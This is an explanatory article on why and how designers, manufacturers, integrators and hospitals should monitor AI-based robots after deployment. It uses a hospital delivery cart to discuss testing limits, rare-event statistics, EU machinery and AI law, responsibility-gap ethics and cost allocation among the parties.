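# Monitoring AI-based robots after deployment: the duties of designers and operators

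## What is an AI-based robot, and why can testing not reveal all its risks?

An AI-based robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and acts on them physically, and whose behaviour depends at least partly on learned software. Training on data sets the working parameters of this software, so programmers don't write out its rules one by one. Arms that pick unfamiliar parcels, machines that harvest fruit and carts that carry medicines through hospitals can all be AI-based robots. Manufacturers test these machines before selling them, but some failures appear only once the robot is at work. Monitoring after deployment means watching for these failures through software that checks the robot as it runs, stored records, human supervisors, and accident reports to manufacturers and authorities.

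An engineer can read the instructions of a conventionally programmed robot and, at least in principle, find out what it will do in a given situation. A welding arm on a car line, for example, moves through the same stored positions all day, and a switch stops it if someone opens the gate of its cage. An engineer can't look up what a learned model will do in the same way. A network trained on images of corridors estimates where the obstacles are in each new image, but it contains no instructions specifically for drip stands or wheelchairs.

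The boundary between the two is not sharp. The monograph *Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) treats the difference as one of degree, since conventional automation already corrects itself through feedback. An industrial arm that grasps a part again after it has shifted is near one end of the scale, and a robot that has to infer what someone wants from a spoken instruction is at the other. Many machines mix the two approaches. A survey also titled *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) notes that a robot's functions can be handled by one model or spread over learned and engineered components. A cart with learned vision and an ordinary emergency-stop button is still an AI-based robot.

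### The parties, and a hospital robot as the example

One example is a hospital delivery robot, a cart with drawers that carries medicines and samples between the pharmacy, the wards and the laboratory. In this example, one firm builds the robot, another supplies the learned model that steers it, a third installs it, and the hospital runs it.

| Party | What it does | In the hospital example |
|---|---|---|
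| Designer | Decides how the robot and its software work | The manufacturer and the model supplier, each for its own part |
| Manufacturer | Places the robot on the market under its name and carries most duties under product law | Builds the cart, its sensors and its brakes |
| Model supplier | Trains the learned model | Delivers the model and later versions of it |
| Integrator | Installs the robot and combines it with other equipment | Maps the building and connects the cart to lifts and automatic doors |
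| Operator | Runs the robot day to day | The hospital |
| Remote supervisor | Watches or assists robots from a distance | A technician who helps when a cart gets stuck |

The example is invented, but it closely resembles real deployments. In its announcement of Moxi 2.0, Diligent Robotics (2026) reports that its delivery robots are in more than 25 US hospitals. *Deploying Robots in Everyday Environments* (Mitrevski, Thoduka and colleagues, 2022) describes a project on hospital transport robots that planned for remote help because a skilled technician would not always be on site. Real firms often fill several of these roles at once. Diligent both builds its robot and trains the model, which removes one point where information can get lost between firms.

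The term "operator" is easily misread in this field. In the EU AI Act, it means any provider, product manufacturer, deployer, authorised representative, importer or distributor, according to the amended text of *Article 3* reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) describes this as an overarching category that includes product manufacturers to cover AI embedded in products. The hospital and the firm that built the cart can therefore both be operators under the Act. The hospital is, more exactly, a deployer, which is a body that uses an AI system under its own authority. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and then markets it or puts it into service under its own name.

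Machinery law defines "operator" differently again. In the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, operators are the people who install, run, adjust, maintain, clean, repair or move a machine. That includes a cleaner who wipes down the cart, but probably not the hospital as an institution. The regulation also uses the term "economic operators" for manufacturers, authorised representatives, importers and distributors, a group that does not include the hospital. These definitions matter because an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 makes the Machinery Regulation the primary technical framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine, as EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains. Where no statute applies, "operator" has its everyday meaning of the organisation that runs the robot.

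### Failures, harm and liability

A failure is an event in which the robot does not meet a task or safety requirement, whatever the cause. Gao and colleagues give the example of a gripper that closes without securing a cup. The robot may have used an outdated estimate of the cup's position, chosen a poor grasp, or moved too late.

In the Machinery Regulation, a hazard is a potential source of injury or damage to health, and risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The moving weight of a loaded cart is a hazard even when everything works. An incident is an event that caused harm, and a near miss is one that could have caused harm but did not. If the cart's vision model fails to detect a patient's outstretched foot in a waiting area, the result is an incident if the cart rolls over the foot and a near miss if the patient pulls it back in time. The software failed in the same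 way in both cases, but the near miss is easier to overlook because nobody was hurt.

Stopping a robot immediately can be hazardous when it is balancing, supporting a load or in contact with someone, according to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey from the robotics group SparkLab and several universities. Even the cart, which is less likely to fall over, could stop in front of a lift that an emergency team needs.

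Strict liability, one of the law's two main ways of deciding who pays for harm, does not require proof of carelessness. Under strict product liability, a patient injured by a robot would still have to prove that the robot was defective and that the defect caused the injury.

Negligence is liability for harm that someone caused by failing to take reasonable care. Here the patient would have to show, for example, that the hospital ignored repeated complaints about the cart when a reasonable hospital would have acted, and that its inaction led to the injury.

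### What tests before deployment leave out

A test plan covers only a sample of the situations a robot will meet, and no full list of those situations exists for a hospital. The Shanghai team describes the physical world as open, continuous and impossible to enumerate in advance. Mitrevski and colleagues name constant foot traffic and the use of lifts as difficulties for hospital transport. A tester can stage a crowded corridor, a wet floor, a dimmed night ward and a bed coming out of a lift, but staging every combination of them is much harder. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* notes that laboratory and simulated trials commonly restrict the objects, the workspace, the length of the task, the communications and the human contact. A simulation is only as accurate as its model of the world, and physical trials cover only the scenarios and hours that someone pays for.

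Learned software adds another difficulty, distribution shift, in which the robot meets conditions unlike its training data. A vision model produces an output for any image, even one of a kind it has never processed, and nothing guarantees that the output is any good. If the model supplier trained on corridors with matt walls and the hospital opens a wing with mirrored lift doors, the cart may mistake a reflection for a corridor. After a change, the robot may also still recognise objects but fail to handle them. Gao and colleagues remark that recognising a new cup does not settle how to grip it. They add that the task, the surroundings and the robot's body can all change together, which makes it hard to tell what needs correcting.

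Some of the change comes from the people around the robot. Staff who notice that the cart always gives way may start cutting in front of it at distances no tester tried. The robot itself also changes as its sensors get dirty and its brakes wear.

Risks can also arise when different parties' work is combined. The model may pass the supplier's tests and the cart may pass the manufacturer's, but the two may still fail together because the supplier assumed a camera mounted higher than the one on the cart. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* treats incompatible assumptions between separately verified components as a recurrent problem. In this example, the integrator may be the first party to see the complete system running in a real building.

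After software updates, a deployed robot may differ from the one that was tested. According to the same survey, nobody can presume that evidence from one configuration remains valid after a material change. For example, Diligent Robotics bases the design of Moxi 2.0 on five years of operation. The company says the earlier platform often had to move conservatively, while the new one has different sensors, perception 10 to 15 times faster and a new learned model, and can move with more confidence. It also says that safety does not suffer. That may well be right, but five years of experience largely with a slower and more cautious machine cannot establish it alone.

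"Learning in use" can refer to several processes. Gao and colleagues distinguish execution, in which new observations change the robot's next action but not the model's parameters, from training, in which recorded experience changes the parameters. A robot can also store records or skills in a memory that alters its later behaviour without retraining. Diligent collects experience from its fleet, trains on it in the cloud and sends out the result as software updates. The learning therefore reaches the hospital in steps, and the company can test each version before sending it out. If a robot changed its own parameters during a shift, there would be no such opportunity for testing unless its designer had built one in.

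The Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to include in their risk assessment hazards that may arise as a machine's "self-evolving behaviour" develops, and its recitals extend the assessment to software updates that the manufacturer already foresees. But the duty to assess evolving behaviour covers only hazards that are foreseeable, when the machine goes on the market, as part of an intended evolution. Some such limit is unavoidable, since manufacturers cannot assess unforeseeable hazards. Whether this limit creates a duty to monitor the machine afterwards is a separate question.

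### Rare events and the rule of three

Even if the hospital and the software never changed, testing would miss rare failures because it covers a limited number of hours. If the manufacturer runs the cart for 10,000 hours and it never hits anyone, the true collision rate could still be above zero.

Let *p* be the probability of a collision in any one hour, and assume that the hours are independent of one another. The chance of getting through *n* hours without a collision is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record would come about by luck only 5% of the time:

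(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which is called the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it for samples larger than 30 to surgeons who might take a complication rate of zero as proof of safety.

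After 10,000 hours of testing without a collision, the upper bound is about 3 collisions per 10,000 hours. That is a low rate for one cart, but a fleet that runs 10,000 hours a day could have three collisions a day and still be consistent with the test. Such a fleet is plausible, since it would take about 560 robots running 18 hours a day, the maximum that Diligent Robotics gives for Moxi 2.0.

Three collisions a day is an upper bound, not a forecast. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticises the rule for its pessimism, which compounds when an analyst combines several such bounds, for instance one for each type of failure. The criticism is fair, but a test can miss a serious risk even when the true rate is well below the bound. Suppose the true rate is one collision in 30,000 hours, a ninth of the bound. A 10,000-hour test would then record no collisions about 72% of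 the time, and the fleet would still hit someone every three days on average.

The fleet runs 3.65 million hours a year. To support a claim that it will have no more than one collision in that time, the manufacturer would need about 11 million hours without a collision, which would take the whole fleet three years. A manufacturer seems unlikely to do that before the first sale, so evidence about failures this rare has to come mostly from robots in use.

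This reasoning rests on two assumptions that favour the manufacturer. The first is that the hours are independent, which they may well not be. If the 10,000 hours come from ten hospitals, and the collision depends on a feature of the building such as a mirrored door, the test is closer to ten trials than to 10,000. A number this small requires the exact formula, which gives a bound of 26% for *n* = 10, so up to about a quarter of all hospitals could have the feature that leads to a collision.

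The other assumption is that the test conditions match those of use. The bound does not cover distribution shift, no matter how many more hours the robot is tested in the same corridors. An update to the model raises the same problem. Strictly, the count of clean hours starts again at zero for the new version. A manufacturer can argue that the old hours still count for the many parts of the software that did not change, but it then has to show which parts those are and that the update does not affect how they work together.

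## Why should limited foresight create a duty to monitor?

It seems unfair to blame anyone for a failure that nobody could have foreseen. After a cart has rolled over a patient's foot, the manufacturer may truthfully say that it ran every sensible test and that none of them showed the problem. The argument for monitoring grants this and derives a duty from it:

1. Some risks of an AI-based robot come to light only when the robot is in use.
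2. Those who release the robot expose other people to these risks.
3. Some of those parties can find some of the risks during use at reasonable cost.
4. Anyone who exposes others to a risk must take reasonable steps to find it and reduce it.
5. Therefore the parties who can look must look, and must act on what they find.

Only the fourth premise is a moral one. Without it, the others describe a situation but ask nothing of anybody.

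### Do the premises hold?

The first premise follows from the limits of testing. Longer trials would uncover some rare failures, but nobody can test a robot in a hospital wing that has not been built. Stein and Dunlop (2024), in *Safe beyond sale*, an article for the Ada Lovelace Institute, likewise argue that many harms from AI cannot be reliably anticipated before release, though they write mainly about general-purpose models. The unknowns are mostly what will trigger a failure and how often it will happen, since everyone involved already knows that a loaded cart can hit someone.

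The manufacturer sells the cart, the hospital switches it on, and the model supplier sends new versions, so all three share in the release. The people in the waiting room had no say. A porter with a trolley also runs over feet, and the cart may do so less often, which is a good reason to allow it. The European Commission's *Report on the safety and liability implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) makes a similar point about cars, where human error causes most accidents. But the comparison with the porter depends on the cart's real accident rate, which someone has to measure in use.

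The risks can be found at reasonable cost for some robots but not for others. Connected products at least make it easier to act on a risk once it is known. The Commission cites a smartphone producer that recalled a device in 2017 and used a software update to cut its battery capacity to zero, so that people would stop using it. That producer already knew about the danger, and detecting an unknown one is harder. A manufacturer could also build a cart that keeps no records and sends no reports, which would make risks expensive to find, but that expense would be a poor excuse because the manufacturer chose the design.

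The moral premise is the most open to dispute. According to the Commission, producers who "become aware" of a safety risk during a product's life already had to inform the authorities and take action. That duty begins only when a firm knows of a risk, so the firm can avoid it by not looking. A duty to take reasonable steps to find risks prevents this.

The argument that the manufacturer's duty ends at the sale, when the buyer takes over the machine and its risks, is plausible for a welding arm, because the buyer can read in the manual what the arm will do. It is weaker for a cart with learned steering, because no manual can list what the cart will do in every corridor, and the manufacturer may go on changing the software for years after the sale.

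The duty is also limited to what is reasonable. A firm can be expected to read the week's complaints, which costs little, but not to send a technician to walk behind every cart, which would cost more than keeping the porters. It should spend more on looking for harms that would be more serious.

### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) gives the best-known reason to doubt that anyone is responsible for what such machines do. He starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. An ordinary machine's operating manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator by specifying what the machine will do. The operator is then responsible for the consequences if the machine works as specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if it does not.

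Machines that learn in use upset this division. Matthias imagines an office lift that adapts to the traffic in the building and one day keeps an executive waiting for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had changed its own parameters since the sale and that nobody could have predicted this behaviour. In another example, a robot dog learns that galloping saves battery power and runs into a small child. It is hard to say what the manufacturer or the parents did wrong. A machine that learns by trial and error has to make errors, so the designer cannot remove them all without stopping it from learning. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a gap in which nobody can justly be held responsible.

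Matthias's argument is strongest for robots that change their own parameters while they work. A manufacturer has more control over a cart that learns only through tested updates, but not full control, because nobody can inspect a trained network and see what it has learned. Matthias adds that a mobile machine acts outside its creator's "observation horizon", so the creator may not hear of a fault until much later. That delay depends on the design, and is at most a day if a cart sends its manufacturer a report every night.

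In a footnote, Matthias concedes that the lift manufacturer might still be responsible for selling such lifts without properly warning of the dangers. He calls this a different point, but it is the important one for monitoring. Although the designer does not control each turn the cart takes, the designer decides whether to sell it, what warnings to give, what it records and whether anyone reads the complaints, and can be held responsible for those decisions.

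*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press handbook, goes further and denies that autonomous machines necessarily create a responsibility gap. It names three conditions for moral responsibility: the person helped to cause the outcome, decided freely, and knew or should have known what might follow. Control at the moment of the accident is not required. If a driver with epilepsy has a seizure, loses control of the car and injures a cyclist, most people would still hold the driver responsible, because the driver knew of the risk and chose to drive. Similarly, someone who uses a self-driving car knows that it might hit a cyclist, even if nobody can say when or where.

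The chapter treats the user as the most obvious person to hold responsible. This fits the driver, who knows the diagnosis, better than the hospital, which learns about the cart's weaknesses mainly from the manufacturer. If the manufacturer has received reports of near misses at mirrored lift doors in four other hospitals and has not shared them, the manufacturer's position is closer to the driver's.

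The chapter also allows that a gap may remain where the consequences are unforeseeable. Monitoring can narrow that gap over time, because once someone has recorded a near miss at a mirrored door, the next one is foreseeable. A firm that doesn't monitor will stay ignorant, but ignorance doesn't excuse someone who should have known, such as a driver who never learned what a red light means. Whether the law excuses a manufacturer for risks that nobody could have known about is a question of liability.

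The duty to monitor would remain even if there were a real gap in blame. The chapter distinguishes blame for an outcome from the duties that come with a role, and applies the alleged gap only to blame. It also argues that a gap might do little harm, since a programmer can correct the fault and prevent a repetition without anyone being punished. But the programmer first has to learn of the fault, so this argument also depends on monitoring.

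For the hospital cart, a more common difficulty may be that too many people are partly responsible. The chapter's example is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized in March 1987, killing nearly 200 people. Someone had left the doors open, someone else had failed to check them, and the designers had also made mistakes. It was hard to work out how much responsibility each of them bore. A robot accident involving a manufacturer, a model supplier, an integrator and a hospital could easily raise the same difficulty.

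### Meaningful human control

Another response to Matthias is to design machines and the organisations around them so that no responsibility gap opens. The idea of meaningful human control comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, where campaigners and governments wanted people to keep control of decisions to use force. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) make the idea more precise by setting two necessary conditions for it, which they also apply to self-driving cars.

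They call one condition tracking. It requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and the relevant facts in its environment, and to respond differently when these differ. They illustrate a failure of tracking with software that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. It did well on its usual pictures but would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. A cart might likewise avoid patients in every test because they all wear pale gowns, and then fail to avoid a visitor in a dark coat.

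The other condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case in which programmers know a weapon's limits but regard the commanders as answerable for its use, while the commanders accept that they are answerable but overestimate the weapon. Nobody in this case meets both parts of the condition. The same would be true in the hospital if the model supplier knew about the trouble with reflections but assumed that the hospital was dealing with it, while the hospital manager knew she would have to answer for accidents but had never heard of the problem.

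The term "tracing" comes from cases such as drunk driving. The driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash, but the responsibility traces back to the earlier decision to drink. The same reasoning applies to a manufacturer that sells a cart with no way to detect failures. The manufacturer may have been unable to know about the fault on the day of the accident, but it could have chosen a different design earlier.

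Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven present their conditions as design guidelines and require that a system respond to human reasons "demonstrably and verifiably". Distribution shift can end that responsiveness even if nobody changes the robot, so a demonstration from before the sale does not stay valid indefinitely. They also hold that users must check whether a system allows them to do what they ought to do, and that designers must not make this check unduly difficult. Together, these requirements come close to a shared duty to monitor. A remedy can change the robot's surroundings instead of its software. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for automated cars, and a hospital could put matt film on its mirrored doors.

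The theory does not settle how responsive a robot has to be, or whose reasons count when a nurse wants the cart to hurry and a patient on crutches wants it to slow down. It does rule out the easy solution of putting someone in front of a screen with too little information to intervene and blaming them afterwards.

### Release as an experiment

A different case for monitoring comes from research ethics. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, van de Poel (2015) calls a technology experimental when people have too little experience of operating it to readily judge its risks and benefits. Introducing such a technology is an experiment on society, even if nobody calls it one. Van de Poel examined three codes for research on human subjects, the Nuremberg Code, the Helsinki Declaration and the US Common Rule, and adapted their requirements into sixteen conditions for new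 technology.

One condition is that people first use all other reasonable means of learning about the risks. Another is that they monitor data and risks, with attention to privacy. Those in charge must also be able and willing to change the experiment or stop it. In the numbered argument, releasing a robot creates a duty to monitor it. Van de Poel's conditions lead to a stronger conclusion. For him, monitoring and the ability to stop help to make the release acceptable, so a firm that can neither monitor the robot nor stop it should normally not release it. Exceptions are possible because he regards the conditions as obligations that weightier moral reasons can override, and he warns against using them as a checklist.

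Robots can be hard to withdraw once an organisation depends on them. A hospital that has dismissed its porters cannot easily take the carts off the wards, even if every cart has a working stop button. Van de Poel therefore also asks for a flexible set-up that avoids locking society into the technology. For the hospital, this might mean keeping some porters until it has seen that the carts work well.

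Van de Poel asks that people be informed, that a democratically legitimate body approve the experiment, and that those affected can influence it and withdraw from it. He does not ask for informed consent from every person affected, because it may be impossible to identify them all, each would have a veto, and the information they would need may not exist yet. A hospital would find it difficult to let patients withdraw, since those on the ward have to use the same corridor as the cart. Patients are also often frail, and van de Poel requires that vulnerable people either stay out of the experiment, receive extra protection or particularly benefit from it.

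Medical trials have an investigator in charge, but the introduction of a technology usually does not. Van de Poel therefore requires a clear division of responsibility for monitoring, adapting and stopping the experiment. Otherwise, a robot's manufacturer and the hospital using it could each assume that the other is monitoring it.

A technology can also stop being experimental in one respect but not in another. Van de Poel's example is nuclear power, which has been used for more than fifty years, a short time compared with the 10,000 years for which some waste must be stored safely. Similarly, putting a new steering model in a familiar cart makes only its steering experimental again.

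### What the European Commission concluded

The European Commission raised similar concerns about product law in a 2020 report. It accepted that the behaviour of some AI systems may be impossible to determine fully in advance, so the risk assessment made before the sale may no longer describe the product. It suggested a new assessment when a product changes in important ways during its life, for example by taking on a function the manufacturer did not foresee. It also stated as a guiding principle that producers must ensure that products are safe throughout their life cycle. The report does not spell out a general duty to look for changes, but a new assessment can only happen if someone notices them.

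A year later, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) on machinery applied this doubt directly to robots. Its list of the old Machinery Directive's shortcomings included a concern about whether manufacturers can fully assess the risks of machine learning before they sell a product. It also raised a concern about software updates that change how a machine behaves after the sale.

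The European Commission's accompanying *Impact Assessment* (2021) explains that the old directive applied when a machine went on the market and bound manufacturers but not users. A separate directive set minimum safety rules for equipment used at work. The assessment also mentions that nobody tracked workplace accidents with industrial robots at EU level. The Commission thus had doubts about assessment before sale but lacked the accident figures that could have shown how serious the problem was.

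The final regulation responded in part with more scrutiny before sale. According to Parltrack, a website that follows EU legislation, it required an outside body to assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. An outside assessor is more independent than the manufacturer and may catch careless work. But the assessor can't test the cart in the building as it will be next year either, so this measure alone does not remove the Commission's doubt.

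### Objections to the duty

Monitoring could become an excuse for releasing robots too early. A manufacturer under pressure to sell might skip a costly trial and promise to watch the carts closely instead. Under van de Poel's framework, this is not allowed, because the manufacturer must first use other reasonable means of learning about the risks. If a week's trial in a building with mirrored doors would have revealed the problem, later monitoring does not excuse the manufacturer for skipping the trial. The word "reasonable" is a weak point, because the firm that wants to sell the robot often also decides when it has tested enough. Outside assessment is more useful here than against unforeseeable risks.

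A more troubling objection is that everyone else learns from harm to the first victims. The manufacturer learns about the mirrored doors because a cart has hit someone. Van de Poel's answer is to contain the risks and to increase the scale of use deliberately and gradually. Suppose that a hidden fault causes one collision in 30,000 hours, and that the manufacturer needs 30 days after the first collision to find and correct it. A fleet that runs 10,000 hours a day would hit about ten more people in those 30 days. A pilot project with 20 carts, each running 18 hours a day, would have an expected 0.36 further collisions, so it would probably hit nobody else.

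The pilot project produces evidence slowly. At 360 hours of operation a day, the first collision would come after 83 days on average, so a manufacturer that saw no collisions in two months might expand too soon. Recording near misses can provide evidence sooner. If they were ten times as frequent as collisions, the carts would record the first after about eight days on average, quite possibly before anyone had been hurt.

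Some people will still get hurt, and van de Poel requires compensation where the harm is irreversible. In its 2020 report, the Commission asked for views on strict liability for AI applications that expose the public to particular risks, and named package delivery robots as a possible case. It also suggested the possibility of compulsory insurance, so that victims would be paid even if the firm had no money. Compensation makes the arrangement fairer, but it doesn't give victims a choice about taking part. The objection therefore still partly holds, and it is a good reason to start with few robots, at low speed and away from the frailest patients.

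The duty may also be too demanding for small firms. According to the European Commission, 98% of companies in the EU machinery sector are small or medium-sized. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the Commission's proposal, mentions lowering barriers for them by adapting the fees for conformity assessment. This helps firms pay to get a machine approved, but they would still bear the cost of monitoring it for ten years.

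The duty extends only to reasonable steps, and a firm with 20 carts has fewer reports to read than a firm with 500. But a patient's foot is just as vulnerable to a small manufacturer's cart as to a large one's. A firm that cannot afford to monitor 500 carts can sell fewer of them or pay another company to monitor them.

Small firms also have too few robots in use to detect rare failures quickly, a problem that is harder to solve with money. With five carts running 18 hours a day, a manufacturer would wait about 333 days on average for a collision that occurs once in 30,000 hours. It could monitor its carts perfectly for most of a year and learn nothing about the fault. Small manufacturers therefore need to learn about rare failures from each other's robots, which requires a shared reporting system. Experience in other industries suggests that collecting reports is not enough. Stein and Dunlop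 note that incident reporting in healthcare works best when combined with standardised corrective action, and that investigations by transport safety boards have sharply reduced deaths, but only in high-income countries.

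## Who can build monitoring into a robot, and what can each party see?

Whether a step to find a fault is reasonable depends on who has to take it. A hospital can ask its nurses every morning how the delivery cart behaved, but it can't inspect the learned model that steers the cart. The model's supplier can, though its staff may never have visited the hospital.

### What each party has access to

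The model supplier knows which images went into training and can inspect the values that the network computes between input and output. Some of these values can serve as warnings, such as a score for how much a new image differs from the training images. The manufacturer can use such a score only if the supplier builds it in and passes it on. The supplier is also best able to retrain the model, but after delivery it learns how the model performs only if someone sends data back.

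EU law has begun to regulate what suppliers must pass on. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amends the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. Anyone who supplies a model for such a system must agree in writing with the system's provider on what information, technical access and help the provider will get. Most free and open-source components are exempt. When another firm takes over the role of provider, for example by substantially modifying the system, the original provider must tell it about known limitations and failure modes. This duty does not apply if the original provider had clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. These rules may not bind the cart's makers directly, since the Machinery Regulation is now the main framework for the cart's safety functions. They are a good starting point for a contract, though.

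The manufacturer has the widest technical access. It can read wheel speeds, motor currents and battery voltage, and compare the model's output with the cart's actual movement. In their project on hospital transport robots, Mitrevski and colleagues describe two simple checks, which test whether the robot's computer recognises the laser scanner and whether the scanner is sending messages. A cart could pass both while its model mistakes a reflection for a corridor, so the manufacturer also needs access to the model's inputs and outputs. Even then, it has no record of anything the sensors missed.

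The integrator works with the signals that pass between the cart and the building, which show, for example, whether the lift confirmed a call and where the wireless network drops out. Mitrevski and colleagues analysed possible failures of each robot and of the whole installation, including the central server and the interface for hospital staff. The integrator is well placed to do this analysis at the start, but its access often ends when it hands over the system. If the hospital replaces the lift controls two years later, the integrator may never find out.

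The hospital gets few technical signals but can readily observe the consequences. *Operation and Monitoring of an AI System*, a teaching chapter on data protection law, recommends logs for finding technical problems and conversations with operating staff and affected people for finding harm. If a cart knocks a drip line loose and drives on, its log may record a normal trip, but the nurse who reattaches the line knows the trip was not normal.

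The hospital can also act without changing the software. In the chapter's example, a university's forecasting system works badly for students from unusual backgrounds, so the university could forecast their results by hand. Likewise, the hospital could send porters instead of carts into the wing with the mirrored doors until the manufacturer fixes the fault.

The remote supervisor sees the camera pictures and status messages that the cart transmits, often only after it has got stuck. Mitrevski and colleagues planned an interface through which remote technicians could read data and run tests. Their robots were to copy stored data to the central server after finishing a mission and returning to the charger, so a technician who relied only on those copies would get no data from a cart that failed to return. However, a supervisor who serves many hospitals may be the first to notice that carts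 keep getting stuck at the same kind of door.

| Party | Signals it can access | What it can change | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model supplier | Training data, test results, the model's internal values | The model and any warning score it produces | The cart in use, unless someone sends data |
| Manufacturer | Sensors, motors, brakes, the model's inputs and outputs; data from all connected carts | Hardware, software, speed limits, what the cart records | The inside of a closed model; events the sensors miss |
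| Integrator | Messages between the cart and the lifts, doors and network | Maps, routes, connections to the building | Changes after handover; the inside of the model |
| Hospital | Complaints, injuries, near misses, building works | Routes, hours, floors, staffing; whether the cart runs at all | The inside of the model; events at other hospitals |
| Remote supervisor | Live pictures and status messages | The cart's current task or movement | Anything outside the camera's view; faults that trigger no message |

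### One site and the whole fleet

Suppose an update doubles the rate of a fault, such as braking too late at a doorway, from 1 to 2 per 10,000 hours. A hospital whose carts run 1,000 hours a month expects 0.1 such faults a month before the update and 0.2 after it. If the faults occur independently, the first month after the update has an 82% chance of passing without one. Even a hospital that records one can't attribute it to the update, because it would have had about one a year anyway.

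Two hundred such hospitals would together average 20 faults a month before the update and 40 after it. At the old rate, 40 or more faults would occur by chance in only about one month in 19,000. If the manufacturer investigates whenever a month has at least 30 faults, it will raise a false alarm in about 2% of normal months and catch the doubling in the first month about 96% of the time. A single hospital would need almost 17 years to collect as many hours as all 200 collect in a month.

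The manufacturer needs to know how many hours the carts ran as well as how many faults they had, since a fleet that doubles in size will also have twice as many faults. It also has to know which software each cart was running. If the update doubled the fault rate but went to only 20 of the 200 hospitals, the monthly total would rise from 20 to 22, which nobody would notice. The expected number at the 20 updated hospitals would rise from 2 to 4, and even that increase would take several months to establish.

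Pooling can hide a local problem in the same way. Suppose one hospital installs mirrored doors and its expected fault rate rises tenfold, from 0.1 to one a month. The expected monthly total for the fleet rises only from 20 to 20.9. After three months the hospital will have had about three faults, where 0.3 would be normal. Three faults would not prove that anything had changed there, because in about half of all quarters at least one of the 200 hospitals will have three or more by chance. The manufacturer has to call the hospital and ask what has changed to learn about the doors.

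### Where the information gets lost

Mitrevski and colleagues point out that robotics has no standard communication protocol. A robot's parts may send data over different connections, in different formats and at different frequencies. The researchers' recorder therefore used a separate filter to translate the data from each source into a common form. An engineer can write such a filter only if they know the source's format. If the lift company keeps its format secret, the recorder may store the cart's call but not the lift's reply.

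Some hospitals keep their robots off the internet for security reasons, or have basements that the network doesn't reach. If 140 of the 200 hospitals are offline, the manufacturer expects to see faults increase from 6 a month to 12. Chance alone would produce 12 or more in about one month in 50, so the increase is a weaker warning but still usable. The problem would be worse if the offline hospitals differed from the rest, for instance because they are in old buildings with narrow corridors. The manufacturer would then have less data from the hospitals where its carts have the most trouble.

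A sales contract that doesn't mention data makes disputes more likely. The hospital's lawyers may refuse to release corridor images because patients appear in them, and the manufacturer may refuse to show the hospital the logs from the hospital's own carts because they contain trade secrets. Either refusal may have some legal basis, but both leave faults undiscovered.

When a hospital sells its old carts to a care home through a dealer, the manufacturer may keep sending safety warnings to the hospital, and the care home may not know whom to tell about a near miss.

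A manufacturer's insolvency can end the pooling by shutting down its servers. Each of the 200 hospitals would again expect 0.2 faults a month, and nobody would add them up, even though the carts may keep running for years.

A manufacturer can also lose its model supplier, or may have bought a model without a promise of support. It can still detect that the model confuses reflections with corridors, but may be unable to retrain the model. In that case, it can only restrict the cart, for example by lowering its speed near lifts.

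### The cheapest cost avoider

If several parties could prevent an accident, the law needs a way to choose among them. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed one in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). *Guido Calabresi's The Costs of Accidents* (Posner, 2005) summarises his view as being that accident law should reduce the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. In practice, this means making the "cheapest cost avoider" responsible, which is the party that can prevent the accident at the lowest cost.

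Suppose that matt film for the mirrored doors costs €500 per hospital and retraining the model costs €40,000. If only one hospital has such doors, that hospital is the cheapest cost avoider. If all 200 have them, the film would cost €100,000 in total, and it would be cheaper for the supplier to retrain the model. So who should act depends on how common the doors are, which a single hospital can't know.

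The party best at discovering a problem may not be the best at fixing it. *Least-Cost Avoidance* (Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa, 2007) notes that legal scholars have distinguished between the party best suited to weigh costs and benefits and the party best suited to act on the result. This split is common with robots. For example, a manufacturer may work out from pooled data that reflections are causing a problem, and the hospital then puts up film to reduce them.

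Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa also show how the principle can fail when neither party knows the other's costs. Suppose monitoring would prevent a €100,000 accident and would cost the manufacturer €60,000 or the hospital €70,000. Monitoring by either party would be worth the cost. But if each thinks there is an even chance that a court will hold the other responsible, each expects to pay €50,000 in damages, which is less than it would spend on monitoring, so each saves money by doing nothing. They call this the "tragedy of common safety". They prefer regulation with fines for breaking a safety rule, since a fine does not depend on whether an accident happens or on who else might have prevented it.

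Their analysis concerns accidents that either party could prevent alone, such as a collision between two barges, and parties who cannot agree beforehand. A manufacturer and a hospital can agree in their contract. The two parties' efforts also often complement each other, since a complaint from a ward is much more useful together with the cart's log from the same minute. In such cases, it makes more sense to give each party a separate task than to make one solely responsible.

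Posner objects that Calabresi condemned negligence law in his book without studying how that law worked in practice. It is easy to make the same mistake with robots. The manufacturer looks like the cheapest cost avoider for most software faults, but that is a guess until someone compares the actual costs.

### Frontend and backend operators

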